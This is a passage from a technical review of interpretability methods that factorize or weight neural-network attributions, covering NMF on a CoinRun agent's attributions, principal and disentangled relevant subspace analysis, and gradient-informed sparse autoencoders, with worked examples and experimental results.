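Hilton and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the components. To ablate a component v, they multiplied the weights of the next layer by P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖², so that activations along v no longer affected that layer. They had each edited network play 10,000 levels and counted the failures by cause.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
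|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw component removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy component removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw component made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left other failures about as common as before. This is good evidence that the network uses the component to avoid buzzsaws. It also shows that a component found from the value estimate can affect the network's choice of actions, which is a separate output.

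But the network also has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network hit a buzzsaw in 32.20% of levels, so the edit produced only about 39% of the increase in collisions that hiding the buzzsaws did. Repeating the procedure to remove more directions raised this to around 50% at most without damaging the network's other abilities.

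The enemy edit was less precise. Collisions with enemies moving right rose from 0.12% to 0.97%, although Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can turn around.

None of this shows that attributions were necessary to find the components. NMF on activations also produced a buzzsaw component, and Hilton and colleagues did not report the effect of removing it.

### Unexpected signs and unusual frames

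The attributions usually had the expected sign, positive for coins and negative for enemies. But in one frame, the buzzsaw component had a positive score at one position and a negative score at an adjacent one.

Hilton and colleagues' best guess is collinearity, meaning that some things in the game nearly always occur together, such as the coin and the long wall at the end of every level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or it could add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both give the right total, so training doesn't strongly favor either, but the wall's attribution is positive in the first case and negative in the second. If this is right, a negative attribution can accurately describe the network's arithmetic even when the object isn't a bad sign for the agent.

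*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports similar trouble when using gradients with respect to pixels in CoinRun. Buzzsaws sometimes appeared to have positive scores, so the researchers looked only at the scores' magnitudes. By that measure, the wall at the end of the level seemed to matter more to the value estimate than the coin did. This fits with their networks' behavior, since they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level when it was placed elsewhere.

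Frames with extreme outputs caused a different problem. In the frame where the network responded as if the player were a buzzsaw, most components had large positive and negative scores at once, and a substantial part of the attribution lay outside the components. Hilton and colleagues display this leftover part, B − (W⁺ − W⁻)H, as an extra feature, and its size shows when the components are not enough. They suggest that a handful of odd frames among thousands has little influence on the factorization, so the components describe ordinary play. However, the odd frames are often the ones a researcher most wants to explain.

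### Attribution space and activation space

The editing test took a pattern found in attributions and removed it from activations, but attribution space and activation space are generally different. Suppose a feature has direction u in activation space, so the activations are su when its strength is s. If the gradient is g, the attributions are s(g₁u₁, g₂u₂, …). NMF on the attributions then finds the pattern with entries gⱼuⱼ, which usually points in a different direction from u.

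For two channels with u = (1, 2) and g = (4, 1), a feature at strength 1 contributes 4 + 2 = 6 to the output, and its attribution pattern is (4, 2). Removing the direction (4, 2) from the activations (1, 2) leaves (−0.6, 1.2), which changes the feature's contribution to −2.4 + 1.2 = −1.2. Removing u would have left (0, 0) and a contribution of zero. The edit therefore overshoots, and it also leaves the first channel with a negative activation, which cannot occur after a ReLU.

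Dividing each entry of the pattern by its gradient recovers u if the gradient is the same on every input, but there may be no such conversion if the gradient varies. For example, if g = (1, 4) on other inputs, the same feature has the attribution pattern (1, 8) there, and NMF may give it two components. This could be useful because the network is using the feature in two ways, but both components correspond to a single direction in activation space.

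The problem disappears when a component is one-hot, meaning that it has only one nonzero entry. Multiplying that entry by a gradient changes the component's length but not its direction, so the pattern is the same in both spaces. Hilton and colleagues' components were close to one-hot, whether they factorized attributions or activations, and their edit was roughly the same as disconnecting one channel. Its success is therefore not evidence that a pattern spread over many channels can be used in the same way.

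If each component is roughly one channel, ranking the 32 channels by total absolute attribution might have given much the same list, so it is unclear how much the factorization added. A single channel can also respond to more than one feature. One of the network's coin components also responded strongly to the speed display in the top left corner when the player was moving right at full speed. The rows contain no information about position, so NMF could not directly separate coins from white squares in the corner.

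One way to avoid the conversion is to define the components as directions in activation space from the start, as Chormai and colleagues do. They rebuild the activations from these components and then propagate relevance back to each one. Another way is to keep the strengths that NMF finds in the attributions and fit a matching table of activation patterns by least squares. This gives the average activations that accompany each component, although they may include activity that has no effect on the output.

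### Later work

Few researchers have applied NMF to attributions since, and none seems to have published a study that does so in a language model. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) factorizes the activations of another game-playing network, with one row for each square of the chessboard. *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization* (2020) uses a two-part non-negative factorization to separate foreground from background in a heatmap of one image, so its components can't be reused on other images. The team that studied goal misgeneralization applied the CoinRun method again, to frames with the coin in random places. Several components responded to coins, some of them together with buzzsaws or colored ground, but none seemed to detect coins regardless of context.

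For language models, researchers have mostly used NMF to factorize activations, as in the work of Shafran and colleagues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also presents it that way. The sign split would still work despite these models' negative activations, since it works on any table of numbers, but the result would be harder to interpret. A unit gets a positive score when its activation and gradient are both negative, just as it does when both are positive, so one component could combine two opposite states of the same unit.

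The most similar later method is for vision networks, introduced by Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They replaced NMF with a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary has no negative entries, so each component is again a group of channels that contribute together. They computed integrated gradients of the highest logit for 50,000 images in the classifier ResNet-50. They then summed the scores over positions to get one row per image, and kept only the positive totals. A channel that mainly lowers the output, like the saw channel in the example above, would not appear in their components.

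They trained the same kind of autoencoder on activations for comparison, and the two autoencoders reconstructed their data about equally well. They then found the component most correlated with each image class and removed the channels with the largest weights in it. With the attribution components, they had to remove fewer channels to disable the chosen class. This comparison is more systematic than the one for CoinRun, and removing whole channels avoids treating an attribution pattern as a direction in activation space.

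Attribution components also did better in ablations of a vision transformer, although the effects were weaker. In the deeper half of its residual stream, removing the channels picked out by activation components hurt other classes more than the intended one. For language models, Melander and colleagues only measured how long the attributions take to compute. On Gemma-3n, with an input of 128 tokens, integrated gradients took about 8 seconds and a version of gradient times activation took 0.72 seconds.

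In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for recurring patterns of attribution in a language model without factorizing a matrix. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and scored each MLP unit by the absolute value of its activation times its gradient, with the log-probability of the model's top prediction as the target. For each prompt they kept the five highest-scoring units in each layer, which stopped prompts with large gradients from dominating. They then linked units that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and clustered the resulting graph into groups.

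One group of six MLP units promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Removing this group changed the next-token distribution by a median KL divergence of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an". Keeping these six units and four others that score highly on a large share of all prompts, while removing the rest of the 86,016 MLP units in the same six layers, gave a median divergence of only 0.053.

These groups are lists of units with no strengths or signs, so they hold less information than NMF components, but they can be ablated without converting between spaces. They leave most of the model's behavior unexplained. With groups of up to 128 units, Shilov and colleagues could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and the contributions of at least twelve layers on 3.3%.

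## Principal components of relevance

Chormai and colleagues introduced principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) in 2022. It works like PCA, but looks for the directions in activation space with the most relevance to a target output instead of the most variance. Researchers can therefore ablate these directions without converting them from attribution space.

### The relevance of a direction

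On each input, the attributions are bⱼ = aⱼcⱼ, where c is the context vector, and they add up to a·c. To extend this to a subspace, let U be a matrix with one row per unit and k perpendicular columns of length one. The part of the activations inside the subspace is UUᵀa. Using it in place of a gives the relevance of the subspace:

R(U) = (UUᵀa)·c = (Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc).

For a single direction u, this is (u·a)(u·c), the activation along u times the network's response along u.

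Chormai and colleagues derive the formula by inserting a virtual layer, which converts the activations to new coordinates and back without changing the output. The coordinates inside the subspace are h = Uᵀa. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to h is Uᵀc, so gradient times activation in the new coordinates is (Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc). If perpendicular subspaces together fill the whole space, their relevances add up to a·c, the original total.

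PRCA chooses the subspace with the highest average relevance over a dataset:

E[(Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc)] = Tr(Uᵀ E[acᵀ] U).

The matrix M = E[acᵀ] is usually not symmetric. But uᵀMu equals uᵀMᵀu for any u, so replacing M with ½(M + Mᵀ) changes nothing. For a symmetric matrix, the best U consists of the top eigenvectors. The solution is therefore the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of

Σ = E[acᵀ + caᵀ],

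and the average relevance of each direction is half its eigenvalue.

If c = a, then Σ = 2E[aaᵀ] and PRCA becomes uncentered PCA. Like PCA, it has an exact solution that doesn't depend on a random start. But Σ can have negative eigenvalues, because (u·a)(u·c), unlike (u·a)², can be negative. Directions with negative eigenvalues lower the target on average.

### Activations, gradients and attributions

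PCA can also use gradients alone. For a function with gradient g, the top eigenvectors of E[ggᵀ] span an active subspace. On average, the function changes more along these eigenvectors than along the others, and the eigenvalues measure how much more. Engineers use active subspaces to simplify computationally intensive simulations. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (Constantine, 2014) examines how many gradient samples it takes to estimate an active subspace accurately. *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* (2014) traces the term to a 2010 doctoral thesis by Russi.

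Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Subspace of Neural Networks*, applied the idea to the internal layers of VGG-19, an image classifier, with the loss as the target. In layers with thousands of units, a few dozen directions accounted for 95% of the total squared gradient. They compressed networks by replacing the later layers with a simple function of the coordinates along those directions.

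Active subspaces have the opposite weakness to PCA on activations, since a direction can rank first even if the activations never vary along it.

The three-channel game example shows how much the choice of matrix matters. Its channels respond to background, coins and saws respectively, and the value estimate is 0.1·background + 5·coin − 4·saw.

| Method | Matrix | Top direction in the example |
|---|---|---|
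| Uncentered PCA on activations | E[aaᵀ] | (0.99, 0.08, 0.08) |
| Active subspace | E[ggᵀ] | (0.02, 0.78, −0.62) |
| Uncentered PCA on attributions | E[bbᵀ] | (0.06, 1.00, −0.01) |
| PRCA | E[acᵀ + caᵀ] | (0.69, 0.65, −0.32) |

PCA on attributions squares the scores, so a channel that strongly lowers the output ranks as high as one that strongly raises it. PRCA instead averages signed relevance. The saw channel has an average attribution of −2, so on its own it lowers the relevance of a subspace that includes it, even though the network can't recognize danger without it.

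This is less of a problem when the target is usually positive. Chormai and colleagues fit a separate PRCA for each image class, on images of that class only, with the class's logit as the target.

### Rotating and rescaling the axes

Attribution scores for individual units depend on the axes of the layer. Suppose two units have activations (1, 1) and context vector (1, −1). Their attributions are 1 and −1, so the units seem to make strong, opposite contributions. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the activations become (1.41, 0) and the context vector becomes (0, −1.41), so both attributions are zero even though the network's output is the same.

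PRCA gives the same answer in both cases. With the original axes, acᵀ + caᵀ has 2 and −2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the top direction is the first unit, with a relevance of 1. With the rotated axes, the matrix has zeros on its diagonal and 2 elsewhere. Its top direction is halfway between the new axes, which is again the first unit. In general, a rotation Q turns a into Qa and c into Qc, so Σ becomes QΣQᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues and the same eigenvectors expressed in the new coordinates.

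This holds when c is a gradient or an average of gradients. Most versions of relevance propagation divide the output among individual units, so their context vectors already depend on the axes.

In a layer that follows a ReLU, the axes have a natural meaning because the ReLU acts on each unit separately. The residual stream of a transformer has no such operation, so in theory its individual coordinates have no special significance. But Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that some coordinates do stand out. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each dimension's updates separately. The post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this explanation, reporting that language models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent have no special axes. If Adam is the cause,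 the axes partly reflect how the model was trained, and a method that relies on them may pick up effects of the optimizer along with the model's features.

PRCA is still sensitive to rescaling. If the background activations in the example become ten times smaller and the weight applied to them becomes ten times larger, PRCA's top direction moves from (0.69, 0.65, −0.32) to about (0.36, 0.93, 0.02), and its relevance falls from 10.3 to 2.9. Elementwise attributions are unaffected by rescaling but, unlike PRCA, are sensitive to rotation.

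A method from Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation of State and Gradient*, withstands both. They simplify simulations of fluids, in which a disturbance with little variance can strongly affect how the flow develops. PCA tends to discard such disturbances. Their method instead looks for a projection P that minimizes

Tr[E[ggᵀ] (I − P) E[aaᵀ] (I − P)ᵀ],

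which is the average squared size of what P removes, weighted by how sensitive the output is to it. If someone changes coordinates by any invertible matrix T, with a = Tã, then E[aaᵀ] picks up factors of T and E[ggᵀ] picks up factors of its inverse. They cancel in the objective.

The projection can be oblique, meaning that it measures strengths along one set of directions and rebuilds the activations from another. In the example, a single pair of directions is enough to reproduce every value estimate exactly, with the projection measuring along the gradient (0.1, 5, −4) and rebuilding along (3.3, 2.65, −1.85).

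This method averages activations and gradients separately, so it loses information about whether they are large on the same inputs, which the matrix E[acᵀ] retains.

### More relevance than the total

The PRCA direction in the example does much worse. With a constant gradient g and an average activation μ, the matrix is Σ = μgᵀ + gμᵀ. Its top eigenvector bisects the angle between μ and g, and has relevance

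½(μ·g + ‖μ‖‖g‖).

Here μ = (3, 0.5, 0.5), with length 3.08, and g has length 6.40. The total relevance μ·g is only 0.8, but the top direction has a relevance of ½(0.8 + 19.7) = 10.3. The remaining directions therefore have −9.5 between them. The relevances on each input are:

| Input | Top direction | Remainder | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: background and coin | 22.0 | −16.4 | 5.6 |
| 2: background and saw | 17.5 | −20.9 | −3.4 |
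| 3: coin | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 4: saw | −1.5 | −2.5 | −4 |

Because this network is linear, the second column is also the value estimate the network would produce if it kept only the top direction. For the second input, which contains a saw, that estimate would be 17.5.

The excess comes from pairing one unit's activation with another unit's gradient. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) and the context vector is (0, 1). Neither unit contributes, since each has a zero in one of the vectors. But the direction halfway between the units has an activation of 0.71 and a response of 0.71, so its relevance is 0.5. The perpendicular direction has a relevance of −0.5. In the game example, the top direction combines the background channel's large activations with the coin and saw channels' large gradients. For the same reason, a channel that is always off can become part of a top PRCA direction if its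 gradient is large enough.

A direction's relevance can exceed the total because PRCA separates positive terms from the negative terms that normally cancel them, not because the direction explains more than everything the network does.

### Testing one direction with patch flipping

Chormai and colleagues tested PRCA on image classifiers by patch flipping, which measures how well a heatmap identifies the parts of an image that matter. They kept the relevance of a single direction, propagated it back to the pixels, and ranked patches of 16 × 16 pixels by relevance. They then removed the patches from most to least relevant, filling each hole using the surrounding pixels. The score is the area under the curve of the class's output as patches are removed. A lower score is better, because the output falls sooner when the heatmap ranks the important patches first.

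The experiments used 50 ImageNet classes for two versions of VGG16 (TV and ND) and the newer NFNet, and seven scene classes for ResNet18.

| Network and attribution method | PRCA | PCA | Most relevant feature map | Random direction | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16-TV, relevance propagation | 5.36 | 7.92 | 7.67 | 9.28 | 5.97 |
| VGG16-ND, relevance propagation | 4.91 | 6.45 | 6.81 | 8.22 | 4.98 |
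| NFNet, relevance propagation | 3.84 | 6.64 | 4.55 | 5.46 | 3.75 |
| VGG16-TV, Shapley values | 5.75 | 6.07 | 7.30 | 8.82 | 5.30 |
| VGG16-ND, Shapley values | 5.56 | 5.85 | 6.93 | 8.06 | 4.98 |
| ResNet18, relevance propagation | 3.80 | 3.89 | 3.98 | 4.81 | 3.60 |

PRCA found the best single direction in all six settings, and its lead over PCA was large with relevance propagation on VGG16 and NFNet. On NFNet, PCA did worse than a random direction. PCA's direction had an average relevance of −2.22, so the largest pattern in the activations was evidence against the class.

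The lead was much smaller in the other three settings. With Shapley values it was about 0.3, roughly the size of the largest error bars. On ResNet18 it was 0.09, with error bars of up to 0.42. There was little room to improve on PCA there, since its top direction already had a relevance of 1.04 out of a total of 1.19.

More surprisingly, one PRCA direction beat the whole 512-channel layer on VGG16-TV (5.36 against 5.97, where lower is better). Chormai and colleagues suggest that the layer contains inhibitory signals, which hide mildly relevant parts of the image in the ordinary heatmap. The relevance totals fit this explanation, since the direction had 13.63 and the whole layer 11.47, which leaves about −2.2 for the other directions combined.

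They found further support in images altered to produce a misleading heatmap without changing the prediction. For pictures of Tibetan terriers, the heatmap from the first PRCA direction was closer to the original heatmap than to the misleading one. As they added more directions, it came to resemble the misleading one.

But removing negative relevance does not always improve a heatmap. With Shapley values on VGG16-TV, the top direction had a relevance of 44.69 against a total of 17.22, a far larger excess, yet it scored worse than the whole layer. PRCA beat the whole layer in only two of the six settings, and in one of those the difference was just 0.07.

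Patch flipping uses the same attribution method to help choose the direction and to rank the patches, so a direction with little relevance starts at a disadvantage. The test measures the actual fall in the output, but the network keeps all of its activations throughout, so the test cannot show whether the network could make its prediction using that direction alone.

### A version that enforces non-negativity

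Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) tried the more direct test in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*. They wanted to train small networks to copy a large one on a few classes, so they had to find the part of the large network those classes need. They projected the activations of a ResNet18 onto PRCA subspaces of increasing size and measured how well the network still distinguished breeds of domestic cat.

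The original form of PRCA did poorly. Accuracy rose gradually, leveled off, and returned to normal only once the subspace included directions with negative eigenvalues. Before that, accuracy was reasonable for the two classes that the network separated from competing classes by the widest margins, and close to zero for the others. In the game example, too, the negative remainder keeps the second input's value estimate from being far too high.

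Their extension makes three changes. The target is the log-probability of the network's top class minus that of its second choice, so the subspace has to preserve the decision and not just raise one logit. They also center the activations, using ã = a − μ. Finally, they add two terms to the relevance of each direction u:

(u·ã)(u·c) + (1/β)(u·ã)² + β(u·c)².

Writing x for u·ã and r for u·c, this equals (1/β)(x + βr/2)² + ¾βr², which cannot be negative. A direction can no longer lose points because it lowers the target. It gains points for large activations and for strong responses, whatever their signs. The solution is still a set of top eigenvectors, now of

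E[ãcᵀ + cãᵀ] + (2/β)E[ããᵀ] + 2βE[ccᵀ].

The method is close to PCA when β is small and to an active subspace when β is large. By default, Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues choose β so that activations and responses have equal weight.

For the value estimate in the game example, this version's top direction is about (0.15, 0.77, −0.62), which is mostly coin minus saw. Keeping only that direction and the average activation produces value estimates of 8.0, −0.9, 2.5 and −6.4, which are inaccurate but all have the right sign. The original relevance term contributes nothing here, because the gradient is constant and centered activations average to zero, which makes E[ãcᵀ] zero. The improvement therefore comes entirely from combining PCA with an active subspace.

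On the cat classes, the extension restored the original accuracy with about 100 dimensions. This shows that the added terms help, but not that the extended PRCA is better than plain PCA. The distillation experiments compared the two and found a small difference. In five of six groups of classes, students trained with the extended PRCA were 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points more accurate than students trained with PCA. In the sixth, domestic cats, they were less accurate, at 73.1% against 75.1%. Even random subspaces came within about three percentage points of the extended PRCA, probably in part because every student also learned from the large network's final outputs.

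### Separating several reasons for a prediction

PRCA finds a relevant subspace but doesn't necessarily divide it into meaningful parts, because rotating the k directions within the subspace doesn't change their total relevance. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), also from Chormai and colleagues, is designed to give each reason for a prediction its own subspace.

It splits the whole activation space into K perpendicular subspaces U₁, …, U_K, usually of equal size. The positive relevance of subspace j on input i is

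Rᵢⱼ = max(0, (Uⱼᵀaᵢ)ᵀ(Uⱼᵀcᵢ)).

DRSA first combines the scores of each subspace over the n inputs, and then combines the subspaces:

Sⱼ = √((1/n) Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ²), maximize ((1/K) Σⱼ √Sⱼ)².

Squaring the scores favors subspaces that are highly relevant to a few inputs. A subspace with relevance 4 on one of four inputs and zero on the others gets S = 2, while one with relevance 1 on all four gets S = 1. The square roots favor subspaces with similar S. Two subspaces with S = 2 each give an objective of 2, while S = 4 and S = 0 give 1. Without the square roots, one subspace could have most of the relevance.

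This objective has no closed-form solution, so DRSA starts from a random orthogonal matrix U, takes a gradient step, and makes the columns perpendicular again by replacing U with U(UᵀU)^(−1/2). Chormai and colleagues ran 5,000 iterations from each of three random starts and kept the best result. This took about 10 minutes for 512 channels and an hour for 1,536. Because different starts can end in different solutions, DRSA, unlike PRCA, is not guaranteed to find the best one.

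To test DRSA, they divided each layer into four subspaces, made a heatmap for each, and removed the top patches from all four at every step. They compared DRSA with a version that replaces the context vectors with the activations. On VGG16-TV with relevance propagation, where lower scores are better, DRSA scored 2.81, the activation-only version 3.20, four random subspaces 4.07, and the undivided layer 5.97. More than half of DRSA's improvement over the undivided layer thus came from using four subspaces, even random ones, and the context vectors accounted for only 0.39.

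On NFNet, the two versions tied at 1.96. On ResNet18, DRSA scored better, at 2.16 to 2.40, with error bars of up to 0.40. On a different measure, which rewards heatmaps for highlighting different parts of an image, DRSA scored better on every network, including NFNet (1.94 to 1.13). But this measure is computed entirely from relevance scores, so it cannot show that the network's behavior depends on the separation.

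DRSA also detected a known flaw in VGG16-TV, which had learned to associate watermarks of Chinese characters with the class "carton". One of the four subspaces for that class responded strongly to the watermarks. The relevance in that subspace separated images that triggered the flaw from other images with an AUROC of 0.909 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The best cluster from an older method, which groups whole heatmaps, reached 0.842.

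Chormai and colleagues then tested the network on images of cartons and similar objects. Adding watermarks to a quarter of the non-carton images lowered its accuracy from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's unusually high relevance from the carton logit recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images recovered 4.8, but that requires knowing about the watermarks in advance and creating images that contain them.

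## Sparse dictionaries trained with gradients

Sparse autoencoders normally minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², which penalizes errors of the same size equally, regardless of how much they change the model's output. In the three-channel game example, an error of 0.5 in any channel adds 0.25 to the loss. But it shifts the value estimate, 0.1·background + 5·coin − 4·saw, by 0.05 if it is in the background channel and by 2.5 if it is in the coin channel.

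Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that a larger dictionary can keep lowering the squared error by splitting features into more specific ones. In the limit, it could give every data point its own entry. An autoencoder may therefore devote many of its latents to distinctions in the data that the model hardly uses, which leaves fewer for the ones it relies on.

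### How well the size of an error predicts its effect

In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random vectors δ to GPT-2's activations and measured the change in the prediction loss L. The length of δ correlated only weakly with this change. The gradient-weighted size |∇L·δ| predicted the change much better, especially in later layers and for small perturbations, where they expect most reconstruction errors to fall. A perturbation's effect could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction.

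The longest vector in each group was about 14 times as long as the shortest, so the weak correlation isn't due to a narrow range of lengths. But part of the gradient's advantage may come from differences between tokens. The loss has a tiny gradient wherever the model is confident and correct, so the gradient can predict which tokens are sensitive even if it doesn't predict much about which directions matter on a given token.

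In a second experiment, Olmo and colleagues measured the gradient along the difference between two real activations, which should be a combination of feature directions. From layer 3 onward, the loss was more sensitive to changes along these differences than along random directions, even when the random directions had the same covariance as real activations.

Newer evidence suggests that reconstruction error is a poor guide to behavior. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six autoencoders trained at the same place in Gemma-3 1B on three behaviors, including subject–verb agreement. Across prompts, reconstruction error correlated only weakly (−0.11 to 0.03) with two measures of how faithfully the latents' combined effects matched the model's behavior.

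### Three places where influence can enter

To bring influence into the training, researchers can use it to choose which latents are active on each token, use it to weight the reconstruction error, or train the autoencoder directly on the model's output.

None of these factorizes attributions in the strict sense of approximating the attribution matrix B by a product of strengths and fixed patterns. The autoencoder that Melander and colleagues trained on a vision network's attributions does, and is in the last row for comparison.

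| Where influence enters | What the autoencoder approximates | Does encoding a new token take a gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of active latents | Activations | Yes |
| Weighted reconstruction error | Activations, with costlier errors in influential directions | No |
| End-to-end training | The model's output distribution | No |
| Training on attributions | Attributions | Yes |

### The gradient SAE

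Olmo and colleagues' gradient SAE changes one step of a TopK autoencoder, the choice of active latents. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method with a similar name that instead ranks the latents of an already trained autoencoder.

1. Run the language model, record the activations x at the chosen layer, and compute the loss L on the token that actually comes next.
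2. Run a backward pass to get ∇L, the gradient of the loss with respect to x.
3. Compute the encoder's strengths z as usual.
4. For each latent i, take the product of the gradient and the latent's decoder direction dᵢ. Its absolute value |dᵢ·∇L| is how fast the loss changes along that direction, so zᵢ|dᵢ·∇L| estimates how much the loss would change without the latent.
5. Keep the k latents with the largest values of zᵢ + βzᵢ|dᵢ·∇L| and set the rest to zero.
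6. Rebuild x from the remaining latents at their original strengths, and adjust the encoder and decoder to reduce ‖x − x̂‖².

In vector form, the selection rule is

TopK(z + βz∘|W_decᵀ∇L|),

where the columns of W_dec are the decoder directions and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

The last step uses the ordinary reconstruction loss. Gradients affect the dictionary only because latents that aren't selected for a token have a strength of zero and aren't updated on that token. The encoder and decoder therefore have to reconstruct the activations from influential directions. Olmo and colleagues also tried putting gradients into the loss itself, but found that this tended to be unstable and require a lot of compute.

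They set β to 100,000, which offsets the very small gradients. Along typical decoder directions in layer 7 of GPT-2, the average rate of change was between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the attribution term is roughly two to three times as large as the strength. Suppose one latent has a strength of 3 and a rate of 0.5 × 10⁻⁵, and another has a strength of 2 and a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵. Their scores are 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and 2 + 8 = 10, so the weaker latent scores higher. When β was too large, both the reconstruction and the model's loss got worse.

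### Encoding with the next token

An ordinary autoencoder selects its active latents from the activations alone. A gradient SAE also needs a backward pass for every token it encodes, and because L is the prediction loss, it needs to know the next token. So if the same words are followed by "Paris" in one document and "a" in another, the activations before that point are identical, but the active latents may differ. During generation, the next token isn't available, so a researcher would have to wait for it or choose another target. When the model gives the correct token a probability close to one, the gradient almost vanishes and the rule becomes ordinary TopK.

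Olmo and colleagues found that the added compute was not significant compared with a TopK autoencoder when training on GPT-2. It doesn't affect steering, which uses only the decoder directions.

A common test of sparse autoencoders replaces the activations with their reconstruction and measures how much the prediction loss rises. The gradient SAE selects its latents using the same next token that the test uses to score the prediction, while a TopK autoencoder selects them without access to that token. This difference could account for some of the gradient SAE's advantage on the test. Comparing the whole output distribution would reduce the problem, as would selecting latents with a target that doesn't depend on the next token.

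### Results on GPT-2

Most experiments used layer 7 of GPT-2 small, about 14 million tokens of text and 15,360 latents. With the same number of active latents, the gradient SAE reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK and added slightly less to the prediction loss, mainly when many latents were active. It also added less to the loss than TopK in larger versions of GPT-2.

Fewer of its latents were dead, defined as not activating for five batches in a row. This definition also counts latents that activate only rarely. An end-to-end autoencoder usually had even fewer dead latents.

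| Active latents per token | Gradient SAE | TopK | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| 10 | 71% | 81% | 68% |
| 32 | 34% | 43% | 29% |
| 64 | 19% | 26% | 16% |

The largest difference was in steering. For each latent, Olmo and colleagues found the output tokens whose logits its direction raises most when multiplied directly by the model's final matrix. They then added the direction to the activations and measured how much more probable those tokens became. The average increase was more than five times as large for the gradient SAE as for TopK, and unrelated tokens gained less probability.

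Olmo and colleagues looked at 1,000 latents from each autoencoder and found that the most effective ones had about the same effect in both. The gradient SAE had fewer latents that did almost nothing, but its typical effective latent was not five times as strong. They take this as a sign that the method finds more of the model's influential features and does not create directions with unnaturally large effects.

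The test also favors latents that act directly on the output. A feature that works through later layers, such as one that marks a sentence as a question, could matter a lot without raising the logits of any particular tokens when its direction is multiplied directly by the final matrix. Olmo and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear whether the advantage on single tokens carries over to more abstract kinds of steering.

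To check whether the extra influence made the latents harder to interpret, three people judged whether each of 384 latents responded to a single concept, without knowing which method produced it. They rated gradient SAE and TopK latents about equally, and end-to-end latents slightly lower.

The gradient SAE had more latents active on over 10% of tokens, which are difficult to interpret because they may respond to many unrelated things. But it had fewer latents active on over 1%, and its median latent was more specific, active on 0.24% of tokens compared with 0.43% for TopK and 1.10% for end-to-end.

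Its directions were also more closely clustered, which can mean that several latents split one feature. The clusters tended to lie where the loss was most sensitive. In a small sample, the loss's average rate of change rose from 2.07 × 10⁻⁵ for the most isolated latents to 2.86 × 10⁻⁵ for the most crowded, whereas for TopK it rose only from 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.37 × 10⁻⁵. Olmo and colleagues did not settle whether the method separates features that the model distinguishes or makes near-copies of the same influential ones.

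### Weighting the reconstruction error

The more direct answer to the original complaint is to change the price of an error. Let e = x − x̂ be the error on one token and g the gradient of a target output. Three natural costs are:

| Cost | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Σⱼ gⱼ²eⱼ² | Squared error in the attributions of individual units |
| (g·e)² | Squared change in the target, to first order |
| eᵀFe, where F is the Fisher matrix | About twice the KL divergence between the two output distributions |

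The first comes closest to factorizing attributions, and is equivalent to it when the gradient is constant. If the gradient g varies from token to token, so does the pattern g∘d that a dictionary direction d contributes to the attributions. The dictionary is still a list of directions in activation space, which makes it easier to use for ablation and steering.

The second cost lets errors cancel. In the game example, an error of 0.4 in the coin channel and 0.5 in the saw channel changes the value estimate by 5 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.5 = 0, so the second cost is 0, while the first is 4 + 4 = 8. Cancellation is correct if only the value estimate matters, but it lets the autoencoder confuse coins with saws.

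The Fisher loss is the average of (sᵥ·e)² over tokens v drawn from the model's own predictions, where sᵥ is the gradient of the log-probability of v. One sampled token and one backward pass could therefore give an estimate of it during training, without knowledge of the actual next token. This loss alone would barely constrain the autoencoder's output in the many directions that hardly affect the predictions, so it would probably need some ordinary squared error as well.

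No one seems to have published a language-model autoencoder trained this way. *The Geometric Wall* (2026), a study of how the geometry of activations limits sparse autoencoders, notes that standard training measures errors by ordinary distance rather than by their effect on predictions. It leaves an objective based on the output distribution to future work.

Other researchers have reweighted the error for different purposes. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does so to recover the true features behind the activations more accurately, whether or not they influence the output. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to preserve the information that a linear probe (a simple classifier or regression fitted to the activations) could recover. In addition to the squared error, the training penalizes differences between the predictions of probes fitted to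 the original activations and those of probes fitted to the reconstruction.

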